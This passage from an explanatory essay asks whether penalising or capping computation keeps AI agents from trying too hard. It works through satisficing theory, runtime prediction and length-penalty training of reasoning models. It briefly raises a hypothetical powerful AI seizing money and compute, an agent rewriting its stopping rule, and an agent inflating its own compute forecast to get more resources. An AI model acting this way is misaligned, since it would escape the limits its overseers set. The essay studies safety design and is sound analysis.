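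The number of draws can grow even faster when a few options are worth far more than the rest. Suppose that, for any x above 1, a share 1/x² of the options is worth more than x. If the best option so far is worth x, the expected gain from one more draw is 1/x, so the threshold is 1/c and the agent makes 1/c² draws on average. If payoffs are K times larger, the average is K²/c². The table compares these cases with the recounts, using the same c throughout.

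| What the agent searches through | Expected steps at a price of 0.02 | With stakes 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Recounts that each cut the error tenfold | 1 | 3 |
| Values evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Exponential values averaging 0.5 | 25 | 2,500 |
| A share 1/x² worth more than x | 2,500 | 25,000,000 |

Nobody knows which row best describes the plans available to a powerful AI. If a few rare plans, such as seizing money and computing power on a huge scale, would serve its goal far better than ordinary ones, the bottom row is a closer match than the recounts.

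For people, this sensitivity to the stakes is mostly sensible. Schmidtz calls the stakes "crucial" to whether satisficing is rational. The less somebody cares about the difference between a satisfactory toothpaste and the best one, the more reason they have to buy the first satisfactory brand and stop looking. Spending no longer on choosing a house than on choosing toothpaste would be a mistake, and an agent penalised for computation avoids it by thinking longer when more is at stake. That is a problem for safety, however, because the penalty was supposed to keep the agent from trying very hard at anything.

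A stopping-rule satisficer with a target of 0.8 makes five draws on average, whether the tickets pay pennies or millions. Under a penalty on computation, the number of draws depends on the stakes. However, the stopping rule may not survive if the agent can rewrite itself, and the penalty has a better chance of surviving.

### Choosing a method as well as a stopping point

In the ticket model the agent decides only when to stop. A real agent can also choose between methods, some of which use very little computation and give poor answers. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, set out a framework that covers this choice. Their agent chooses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer program, and the machine then chooses the action. Each machine has a complexity on each input. This can be its running time, the memory it uses, the size of the program, or even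 how hard it is to think of. The agent's utility depends on both the action and the complexity, and the agent picks the machine M with the highest expected utility:

EU(M) = Σ P(s, t) · u(s, t, action of M, complexity of M)

Here t is the input and s is the state of the world, which includes everything that the agent is unsure of.

In Halpern and Pass's main example, an agent is given a number and asked whether it is prime. The agent earns $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for saying "pass". Standard decision theory doesn't penalise computation, so under it the agent should always work out the answer. Halpern and Pass observe that many people without a computer would pass on all but simple numbers.

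In this example, the best machine for any particular number prints the right answer, "prime" or "composite", without calculating anything. But the agent can't tell which machine that is, because it doesn't know whether the number is prime. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, since it gives every mathematical statement a probability of 1 or 0. Halpern and Pass therefore allow "impossible" states, in which a composite number counts as prime or a machine finishes sooner than it really would. The agent can then be unsure about arithmetic and running times, just as it can about the weather.

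They also give a version with a deadline. The numbers are below 2⁴⁰, a right answer is worth 10 and a pass is worth 1, but a machine that takes more than 2²⁰ steps (about a million) loses 10, so a late right answer is worth 0. Suppose the agent has a method that is always right and believes it has a 2/3 chance of finishing in time. Running the method to the end has an expected value of 2/3 · 10 + 1/3 · 0, or about 6.7. Running it but passing just before the deadline if it hasn't finished has an expected value of 2/3 · 10 + 1/3 · 1, or 7. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe a "quick-and-dirty" machine of this sort, which is usually right and passes if it doesn't find an answer quickly. The deadline works like a computation cap, because steps before it carry no penalty.

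When computation is penalised, the agent's choice depends heavily on what happens if it is wrong. If a right answer wins $1,000 and a wrong one loses $1,000, guessing beats passing once the agent is more than 50.05% sure. Fewer than 4% of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so if one were picked at random, a machine that always printed "not prime" would earn about $925 on average without doing any arithmetic.

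In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), a right answer instead earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000 and giving up earns $1. The agent has to be about 99.9% sure before an answer is worth giving, and it can gain at most $1 over giving up, so for long numbers it gives up. Penalising computation therefore leads to a careless answer under the earlier payoffs and to no answer under these. The agent answers carefully only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty for the extra computation. The designer of a lazy agent has to set the penalty for errors correctly as well as the penalty for computation.

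### What one more computation is worth

*Principles of metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) is the usual reference for the idea that an agent should choose its computations in the same way as it chooses its actions. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the utility lost by carrying it out. The agent carries out the computation with the highest value, and acts when none has a positive value. A computation that cannot change the decision has no positive value, however much the agent would learn from it. For example, if only one road leads out of the depot, the agent has no reason to work out how busy that road is.

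In the ticket model the agent could judge each draw separately, but that does not work in general. Halpern and Pass describe an agent that has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1 and loses some utility for each signal it reads about the bit. Suppose each signal is right 80% of the time, reading one subtracts 0.03 from the agent's utility, and a correct guess adds 1.

The first signal raises the agent's chance of being right from 50% to 80%. If a second signal agrees with the first, the agent's guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the evidence is tied and the agent is back at 50%. The average chance of being right is still 80%, so an agent that looks only one signal ahead stops after the first. But reading a second signal, and a third if the first two disagree (which happens 32% of the time), would raise the chance to 89.6%. That gain of 0.096 is well above the average penalty of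 about 0.04 for reading the extra signals.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved in *Selecting Computations* that an agent that looks only one computation ahead never computes for longer than the best policy would, but sometimes stops sooner. Short-sightedness therefore makes an agent lazier than the penalty on computation alone would. It also makes the agent worse at its job, because it often takes more than one computation to change the agent's mind.

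Hay and colleagues also proved that when an agent's utility is bounded and each computation carries a penalty c, the best policy carries out at most V/c computations on average. V is the value of perfect information, meaning how much better the agent would expect to do if it knew everything relevant. Beyond that limit, the expected total penalty would exceed the most the agent could expect to gain from computing. In the parcel example, V is 0.1 and c is 0.001, so the limit is 100 recounts. The agent makes two, so the limit can be very loose.

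The limit applies to the average, not to every run. In an example based on theirs, the van's owner can use a courier who is on time half the time or another whose on-time rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. The agent can pay to simulate the uncertain courier's deliveries. At a suitably low price, it does best to continue as long as the simulated successes and failures differ by no more than one. Whenever they are equal, the agent knows only what it knew at the start. It can't recover what it has paid, so if the first simulation was worth buying, the next one is too. Knowing the courier's true rate would be worth only 1/12, but an agent that keeps reaching ties will eventually pay more than that. Long runs of ties are exponentially rare, but no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough.

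Some problems have a fixed limit on how much the agent computes. Suppose one courier's chance of being on time is known and the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Hay and colleagues show that the best policy then runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the penalty per simulation, so a penalty of 0.001 gives a limit of 247. A designer who needs a guarantee for every run and every problem has to add a cap on computation to the penalty.

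The result about averages also suggests a partial answer to the problem of stakes. If the agent's utility can only lie between 0 and 1, perfect information is never worth more than 1, whatever opportunities turn up. With a penalty of 0.001 per computation, the agent then carries out at most 1,000 computations on average. This limit requires both the bound on utility, which caps the stakes, and the penalty, which makes the agent stop checking. A thousand computations may still be enough to come up with a harmful plan, and the limit covers only penalised computation. It also assumes that working out what to compute carries no penalty, although *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes selecting computations optimally as computationally intractable.

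## Can an agent know in advance how much computation a problem needs?

An agent that weighs the benefit of each step of thought against the computation it uses can decide when to stop without knowing how long the whole search will take. The LessWrong reader, however, suggested minimising CPU cycles, and someone replied in 2015 that it can be "difficult to impossible" to know how many cycles a problem will take before solving it. Theorems show that this is correct as a general claim, but programmers have found many ways to work without knowing the number in advance.

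### What theory rules out

No program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop. This result goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If such a checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong about this program.

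No general method can forecast how much computation a program needs, even as a very generous upper limit. Such a method would give, for any program, a number of steps within which the program would finish if it ever did. Anyone could then run the program for that many steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never stop. This would be a way to decide whether any given program halts, which no general method can do.

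The proof is about all programs at once, but particular programs can be easy to forecast. The van's nearest-address method looks through the unvisited addresses once for each stop, so with 60 addresses it makes fewer than 60², or 3,600, comparisons. A computation cap also avoids the problem, because anyone can find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for up to a million steps. For some programs, though, no other method is much quicker, so the forecast takes about as much computation as the work.

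The fewest-cycles rule does not identify a method for every problem, because some problems have no fastest program. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 by showing how to construct a problem such that, for any program that solves it in t steps, another program solves it in about log t steps on all but finitely many inputs. That second program can be improved in the same way, without end.

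Blum built these problems for the proof, and planning a delivery round is probably not one of them. There must also be a minimum number of cycles needed to plan any single round, because cycles come in whole numbers. But, as with the prime numbers, the program that reaches this minimum may just print the answer, and the agent can't tell which program that is.

Strict minimisation fails in practice because looking for a quicker method also uses computation. Suppose the van's agent already has a method that reaches its target in 2 units of computation, and it spends 10 units finding one that takes 1. It has then used 11 units instead of 2. To avoid this, it would first have to estimate whether the search was worthwhile, but that estimate also takes computation, and so does deciding how carefully to make it. Economists who model the effort of thinking call this a regress.

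An agent can avoid the regress if it doesn't insist on using the exact minimum of computation. If it has two methods and doesn't know which is quicker, it can alternate between them, one unit at a time, and stop when either succeeds. It then uses at most twice the computation the quicker method needs, so with the rough and careful planners it has an adequate round after at most 4 units. With ten methods, it uses at most ten times what the quickest needs.

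### Searches that vary enormously

Many search methods can take very different amounts of time on the same problem, so there is no single amount of computation for an agent to know in advance. The objection also assumes that there is one.

*Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) studied programs that fill in a solution one value at a time and backtrack, undoing earlier choices, when they get stuck. One task was to complete an 11-by-11 grid in which each symbol must appear once in every row and column, with 30% of the squares already filled. When several choices looked equally good, the program picked one at random. In 10,000 runs on the same grid, half needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. On a school timetable, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished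 after a million.

These running times have what statisticians call a heavy tail. For large x, the probability that a run takes more than x steps is roughly

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α), with α between 0 and 2

If α is 1, for example, runs over ten times a given length are only ten times as rare as runs over that length. When α is 1 or less, the average running time is infinite. In the grid experiment, the median quickly settled at one backtrack, but the average kept fluctuating however many runs Gomes and colleagues added, so a designer could not have relied on it to decide how much computation to allow.

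Earlier researchers had noticed exceptionally hard problems among others that looked just like them. Gomes and colleagues found that adding a little randomness to the search sometimes let it solve these problems quickly. The difficulty therefore depended on both the problem and how the details of the search happened to fit it, which makes the difficulty even harder to predict from a description of the problem.

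### Working without a forecast

If some runs are short and others very long, abandoning a run and starting again with different random choices can reduce the average number of steps. Suppose a search finishes after exactly 4 steps half the time and otherwise takes a million. Without restarts, it takes about 500,000 steps on average. If the agent restarts the search whenever it hasn't finished after 4 steps, it needs two attempts on average, or 8 steps.

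That requires knowing that 4 is the right place to cut. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman found a schedule in 1993 that works without this knowledge. The agent gives successive attempts the following numbers of steps:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

Most attempts are short, but every length recurs and longer ones keep appearing. In the example, the seventh attempt is the first that can succeed, and it ends at step 12. The next ones end at steps 24 and 28. Since each of these succeeds half the time, the schedule takes about 22 steps on average. That is nearly three times the 8 steps needed by an agent that knew when to cut off each attempt, but far fewer than 500,000.

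Whenever the best possible restart strategy takes ℓ steps on average, this schedule takes at most a constant times ℓ · log ℓ. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which uses the schedule to plan robots' movements, notes that in the worst case no strategy can do better without knowing the running times.

Gomes and colleagues reported that rapid restarts made some hard planning, scheduling and circuit-design problems up to a hundred times faster to solve. By 2019 most leading programs for satisfying logical formulas used restarts, according to *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019). The gain depends on how extreme a program's longest running times are. They are less extreme for the program probSAT, and the same paper reports an average speed-up factor of only about 1.4 for it. Restarts don't help a method that makes the same choices every time.

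Another approach is to use an anytime algorithm, which one can interrupt at any moment and still get a usable answer, usually a better one the longer it runs. The van's planner could start from the rough 110 km round and keep looking for pairs of roads to swap. If it is interrupted, the van can drive the best round found so far. The agent never has to predict how long reaching 100 km would take, only whether the next improvement is likely to be worth the extra computation, which is the same kind of comparison the ticket buyer made. This suits delivery rounds well, but not a search for a timetable without clashes, which may produce nothing usable until it succeeds.

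### Forecasts from experience

A predictor trained on many similar problems may be right often enough about how much computation a new one needs, though no predictor can be right about every program. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) describes models that learn to predict a solver's running time from measurable features of the problem. The models cover solvers for logical formulas, the travelling salesman problem and optimisation with whole-number variables.

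Language models are a harder case because their output is partly random. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports that the lengths of 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts had clear heavy tails. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives six examples from two small models in which the longest answer to a prompt was about two to four times the median length. This variation is far smaller than in the grid search, but it limits how accurate any forecast from the prompt alone can be.

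A model's internal activity contains some information about the length of its answer before it writes anything. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple weighted sum of this activity at the end of the prompt to predict answer length in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On ordinary questions, its error was between 57% and 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. They also estimated the remaining length during the answer. When a smaller model wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was reconsidering, the estimate rose by 73 tokens on average, whereas it fell by about one token at comparable points elsewhere. The estimate may have reacted to the word itself rather than to extra work ahead. The study also left out answers that never finished, which a designer of caps would most like to predict.

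Agents that use tools over many steps are closer to what the 2015 exchange was about. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software faults. On average, the run that used the most tokens on a fault used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Experts' estimates of how long a task would take a programmer were also a poor guide to token use. Of the tasks they rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

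Bai and colleagues then let each model inspect the code and asked it to predict its own token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never above 0.39 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), and every model tended to predict too few tokens. The regress was measurable, since predicting also used tokens. GPT-5.2's predictions used less than 6% as many tokens as the task, but two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens for the prediction as for the task, and their predictions were not the best. Within the Claude Sonnet family, newer models predicted better, so these correlations may understate how well current models can predict.

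A small trial predicts a task's cost much better than inspection does. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five coding tasks, varying the wording of the task and how hard the model was set to think. A forecast for a new task based only on the other four was typically off by 161%. A single trial run on the new task, costing 11 cents, cut that to 36%. A budget would still have to be 1.9 times the forecast to cover the average cost in 90% of the settings, or 1.7 times after ten trial runs. Five tasks are too few to trust the exact figures, but the improvement was large.

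Forecasts also improve once the work is under way. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained a small separate program on records from six models. Before a task started, its forecasts were on average 2.2% worse than those of the best rival method. When updated as the agent worked, they had 27.8% less error than the best rival's. The agents themselves were asked at the start for a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time, but their ranges contained it 52.7% of the time. *OUTLETS* (2026) explains that early forecasts suffer because the prompt cannot reveal the course the answer will take.

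### Which version of the proposal the objection defeats

The objection is correct about the fewest-cycles rule if "fewest" is meant literally. To be sure it had used the minimum, an agent would have to rule out every quicker method, which would use more cycles than it could save. A looser rule, to stay within some factor of the minimum, is still workable because alternating between methods and restarting them both have guarantees of that kind.

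An agent penalised for each unit of computation doesn't have to forecast the total, but its designer needs a rough estimate to set the penalty. At 0.05 points per unit, a delivery round worth 50 points is worth planning if that takes 2 units. If it takes 2,000, the penalty is 100 points and the agent would have done better not to start. If the designer badly misjudges how much computation the work needs, the agent will either compute without restraint or make no deliveries.

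A cap needs even less from the agent, because a counter can enforce it, but it is just as hard to set. A cap that is too low can reduce accuracy. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning scored 72% on basic mathematics when it used its normal amount of about 6,000 tokens per answer, and 53% when limited to 1,024. A cap high enough for unlucky runs allows many runs far more computation than they need. In the grid experiment, a limit of 100,000 backtracks would let 99.5% of runs finish, but half of them would need at most one, and a maximiser has no reason to leave the rest of its allowance unused.

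Restarts narrow this gap. In the example with 4 steps or a million, a cap of 40 steps is enough in all but one case in 1,024 if the agent restarts every 4 steps. The cap can also change as forecasts improve. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded runs and found that stopping rules based on updated forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than fixed caps while letting as many runs finish, though the replay didn't measure whether those runs had solved their tasks. An agent that made its own forecasts could get more computation by predicting that it would need more, so a separate forecaster is safer.

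A designer with no forecast can start with a low cap and double it after each failure. If the task needs N units, the failed attempts together use less than 2N and the successful one uses N. Starting from a cap of 1 unit, the careful round, which needs 500 units, would use 1,011 in total. The cap would increase nine times, and a person could approve or refuse each increase.

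## Do trained models settle for adequate answers when their computation is penalised?

Language models give much shorter answers when researchers penalise length in training, often with little or no loss of accuracy. It is harder to tell whether they also settle for rougher solutions, because the main experiments score answers only as right or wrong.

Computation penalties are older than models that reason in text. In 2016 Alex Graves, then at DeepMind, introduced adaptive computation time, which lets a neural network vary how many internal steps it uses for each input and adds a penalty for those steps to the error that training minimises. PonderNet, which other DeepMind researchers published in 2021, learned a probability of stopping at each step, and training pulled those probabilities towards a pattern the designer chose. With reasoning models, researchers penalise the tokens the model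 writes, including its chain of thought.

### How a length penalty enters training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write a simple length penalty like this:

reward for a correct answer = 1 − γ × length

reward for a wrong answer = 0

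The length is the number of tokens, and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose a model answers the same question three times, correctly in 400 tokens, correctly in 2,000 tokens, and incorrectly in 100 tokens.

| Price γ | Correct, 400 tokens | Correct, 2,000 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.0001 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 0.0003 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.43 |
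| 0.0006 | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.003 | −0.20 | −5.00 | 0 | −1.73 |

The usual training methods make an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its group and less likely if it scores below. When the penalty per token, γ, is 0.0001, training encourages both correct answers. At 0.0003, the long correct answer still scores higher than the wrong one but falls below the average, so training discourages it. At 0.0006, the long correct answer scores lower than the wrong one, and at 0.003 the short correct answer does too. A correct answer scores higher than a wrong one only if it is shorter than 1/γ tokens.

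This penalty differs from the per-unit penalty in the delivery example because it doesn't apply to wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem if it writes 2,000 tokens, and γ is 0.0001. The expected reward for trying is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008, which is more than the 0 for giving up. If wrong answers were penalised for length too, the expected reward for trying would be 0.01 − 0.2, or −0.19, and the model would do best to give up at once. The usual penalty therefore shortens successful answers but gives a model no reason to abandon a hopeless problem early.

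Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use a reward that never ranks a correct answer below a wrong one:

reward for a correct answer = 1 − α · S((length − m)/s)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers to the same question. The function S maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α, which is below 1, sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, m is 1,200 and s is 800. With α at 0.4, the short correct answer gets a reward of 0.89 and the long one gets 0.71. Each answer's length is compared only with the lengths of other answers to the same question, so answers to a problem that needs 10,000 tokens aren't penalised more than answers to one that needs 400.

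### Shorter answers at similar accuracy

Arora and Zanette tested this on two small models from DeepSeek, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's much larger R1. The training used 3,200 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each, and took about 20 hours. With α at 0.1, the larger model's answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, shrank from about 4,000 tokens to about 2,800, and its accuracy fell by one percentage point.

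Later methods penalise length more selectively. Peng and colleagues compare the length of a correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers, and weaken the penalty when the model gets most of its attempts wrong. *SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length at which the model is most often right about each question, and penalises only correct answers longer than that. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the shortest correct answer in the group as a reference. In longer correct answers, it penalises only the tokens beyond that length where the model was unusually unsure what to write next.

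| Study | Model | Tests | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | DeepSeek 7B | MATH500 | about 4,000 to 2,800 | 1 point lower |
| Peng and colleagues | DeepSeek 1.5B | four mathematics sets | 6,612 to 4,908 | 65.0% to 68.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B | three mathematics sets | 8,463 to 5,382 | 73.1% to 74.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | three mathematics sets | 13,040 to 7,747 | 88.5% to 89.0% |
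| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B | four mathematics sets | 4,712 to 2,510 | 74.1% to 75.2% |

The penalty probably explains little of the gain in accuracy. Peng and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model without any length penalty, and its accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.1%, so ordinary training accounts for 3.1 of the 3.5 points in the table. The penalty had more effect on length, since answers shortened by an average of 1,704 tokens with it and 551 without it. Arora and Zanette also saw answers shorten without a penalty (α = 0), perhaps because the models had never had reinforcement learning before, or because the training problems were too easy. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports the same pattern on MATH500. The main comparisons in the other two studies have no such control, so they cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of additional training.

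Some of the gains are also tiny. On AIME 2025, an American competition with 30 problems, Hu and colleagues raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 24.2% to 25.0%. They sampled four answers per problem, so this was one more correct answer out of 120. The 7B model improved from 35.0% to 40.8%, which was seven more correct answers.

### Overthinking

Such large savings are possible because these models overthink, meaning they keep reasoning after it stops improving the answer. When Arora and Zanette asked DeepSeek's 7B model for the sum of 1 and 1, it wrote more than a page.

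Jiang and colleagues measured the waste by cutting off the ends of finished chains of thought. They found where the same 7B model hesitated, often marked by words such as "wait" or "maybe", and made it answer using only its reasoning up to one of those points. Cutting everything after the last hesitation removed 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy on MATH500 only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Going back four hesitations removed 67.4% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6%. However, the experimenters could identify the last hesitation because the chain of thought was already finished, and a model doesn't have that information while it is still answering.

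Hu and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on a question peaks at a middle length, and they estimate where the peak lies. They assume that the lengths of all the answers follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the lengths of the correct ones follow another, with mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′. If the correct answers vary less in length, the best length is

(σ²μ′ − σ′²μ) / (σ² − σ′²)

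If all answers average 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the correct ones average 2,600 with a standard deviation of 800, the formula gives about 1,890 tokens. Hu and colleagues call the assumption "highly idealized", and they estimate the formula's four inputs from only eight answers per question. During training, the estimate was generally below the model's actual answer length, which they take as a sign that overthinking is widespread. But long answers may be wrong more often because a model that is off track keeps writing, in which case stopping it earlier would not have produced a correct answer.

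A model trained to be brief is much more accurate than one whose reasoning is cut off at a similar length. When Hu and colleagues cut off the 7B model's reasoning at about 4,000 tokens, its answers averaged 3,583 tokens and its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 43.0%. The same model trained with ShorterBetter, a rival method that steers answers towards the shortest correct one, used 3,491 tokens and scored 68.3%. Harsh computation caps like the one on Phi-4-reasoning may therefore make brevity look more harmful to accuracy than it has to be.

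Training can also teach a model to follow a limit that changes from one question to the next. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) ended each training problem with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, between 100 and 4,000. Their 1.5B model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for every token above or below the target. A second version treated the number as a maximum and gave a larger reward for a correct answer that stopped early. It sometimes used half as many tokens as the first version, and matched the accuracy of the same model trained without length instructions.

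On mathematics, the first version's answers were on average within about 3% of the requested length, but on other subjects the error was 20% to 40%. The model's learned habit of matching the requested length carried over imperfectly from mathematics, so a designer would still need a counter to enforce a limit.

### When the penalty is too strong

Accuracy holds up under a moderate penalty and can then fall suddenly. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, show this most clearly, because they trained the same models at many strengths of penalty. They used only GSM8K, a set of school word problems, for training, with a reward that adds a bonus for brevity:

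reward for a correct answer = 1 + α/√length

The bonus fades as answers get longer. With α at 4, an answer of 300 tokens earns 0.068 more than one of 600, but an answer of 7,000 tokens earns only 0.008 more than one of 10,000. These are the results for the 7B model, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| Strength α | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6% (1,629) | 92.4% (4,141) | 54.7% (12,816) |
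| 1 | 91.6% (429) | 91.2% (2,015) | 55.0% (9,301) |
| 4 | 90.1% (218) | 91.3% (1,906) | 55.7% (9,058) |
| 8 | 91.9% (139) | 88.5% (1,362) | 50.7% (9,618) |
| 10 | 87.6% (133) | 78.9% (816) | 42.3% (7,242) |

At every penalty strength tested from 1 to 4, the model used less than half of its original tokens on MATH500 and lost between 1.1 and 2.4 points of accuracy. Between strengths 8 and 10, it lost nearly ten more points. The model had trained only on school problems, but it also wrote less on the two harder sets, where this reduced accuracy more than it did on the school problems.

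A correct answer always earns at least 1 here and a wrong one always earns 0, yet accuracy collapsed. Part of the reason may be that short, less accurate answers can earn more on average when α is large. Suppose a model can write 1,000 tokens and be right 95% of the time, or 133 tokens and be right 70% of the time. With α at 1, the long answers earn 0.98 on average and the short ones 0.76. With α at 10, the long ones earn 1.25 and the short ones 1.31. A model can therefore gain reward by giving up accuracy for shorter answers, even though every correct answer earns more than every wrong one, just as the agent in the prime-number example did best by guessing when the penalty for errors was small.

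How quickly answers shorten during training also matters. Arora and Zanette's strongest length penalty (α = 0.4) shortened answers very quickly and lowered accuracy more than the weaker penalties did. They suspect that the model had no time to adapt.

Arora and Zanette also found that a common training step can make the strength of the penalty, α, irrelevant. Many methods divide each answer's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all the answers to an easy question are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer is then α/2 above the average, and the standard deviation is α/√12. Dividing the first by the second gives √3, or about 1.7, whatever α is, so on such questions a tiny penalty favours short answers as strongly as a large one. When Arora and Zanette included this step, length and accuracy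 both fell sharply.

Researchers disagree about how serious these failures are. Peng and colleagues argue that they come from the way the reward combines correctness and length, not merely from badly chosen settings. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, blame the training procedure instead. They used the crudest penalty, cutting off any answer that exceeds a limit, and improved how the model learned from it, partly by normalising rewards over a whole batch of questions. They report answers over 70% shorter and higher accuracy than any earlier method they compared. If they are right, the collapses are better evidence about training methods than about how much reasoning a problem needs.

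Training a model to be brief can also change the form of its answers. Ling and colleagues' models normally put their reasoning in a marked section before the answer. After training, only 26 of 1,319 answers on GSM8K still had this section, compared with 162 of 500 on MATH500 and all 30 on AIME 2024. Ling and colleagues welcomed this as a sign that the model could distinguish easy questions from hard ones. In their example, the model still writes out the arithmetic, but as part of the answer. A penalty can also remove useful checks or make the reasoning harder for people to read.

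### Penalties that fall on hard problems

A fixed penalty per token reduces the reward most on problems that need the most reasoning. At 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 400 tokens loses 0.04 of its reward, and one of 8,000 tokens loses 0.8. Above 10,000 tokens, a correct answer earns less than a wrong one. DeepSeek's 1.5B model used 12,158 tokens on average for AIME 2025 problems before Peng and colleagues trained it.

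Their clearest evidence of harm comes from removing the part of their method that weakens the penalty on questions the model usually gets wrong. This barely changed accuracy on MATH500 (86.3% instead of 86.2%), but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. Hu and colleagues report a similar pattern for ThinkPrune, a method that lowers a token cap in stages. As the cap went from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 22.5% to 20.0% and then 16.7%, while accuracy on MATH500 fell by less than one point.

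Easy school problems may tolerate a large cut in reasoning, but a penalty can still cut too much. Peng and colleagues also tried the plain formula with a fixed γ, and accuracy fell most on GSM8K, the easiest of their four sets. One model's answers shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421, and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. For a second 1.5B model, DeepScaleR, length fell from 1,700 tokens to 224 and accuracy from 86.9% to 77.2%. On AIME 2025, the same penalty shortened answers by only 16% and 22%, and accuracy rose by 1.4 points for one model and fell by 3.6 for the other.

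Most fixes relax the penalty on difficult problems. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes methods that treat long answers more leniently, adjust the penalty to the model's current accuracy, or limit the reward for shortening so that length doesn't collapse early in training. Even Arora and Zanette's simpler reward shortened answers less on harder problems. A model trained with an α of 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K than one trained with an α of 0, but only 22% fewer on AIME 2024.

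This is what developers want from a length penalty, because they use it to save money. Arora and Zanette point out that a company could end up running its models at a loss to match a competitor. They also mention faster answers and lower carbon emissions, and the LessWrong reader similarly remarked that a lazy AI would be greener. The Korean company Naver adopted both of Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards for its own reasoning model, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) explains that such models are expensive to run and that the company wanted to make them practical to deploy.

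Nobody in these studies was trying to restrain what a model might do to reach its goal, which would require a different approach. Someone who wants a powerful system not to try too hard cares most about difficult, ambitious tasks, but on those tasks the best length penalties now let a model think for almost as long as before.

### Less waste or rougher solutions?

When a mathematics problem has one correct answer, only that answer is "good enough". If the answer is 96, 97 earns nothing. A model that reaches 96 in half the tokens has found the same solution with less waste. It resembles an agent under the fewest-cycles rule whose satisficing target happens to be the best possible result, so we can learn little from it about an agent that could choose between a round of 110 km and one of 100 km.

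The models do accept a slightly lower chance of being right. Arora and Zanette's 7B model saved about 1,200 tokens per MATH500 answer and lost one percentage point of accuracy. If a correct answer is worth 1, the shorter answers score better overall when the penalty is above 0.01/1,200, or about 0.000008 per token. The parcel-counting agent faced the same choice when it decided whether another recount was worth the computation. Training can therefore make a model stop checking sooner, as theory predicts for an agent that is penalised for each step of thinking. But the training reward isn't present when somebody uses the finished model, so the model may only have learned how long its answers should be.

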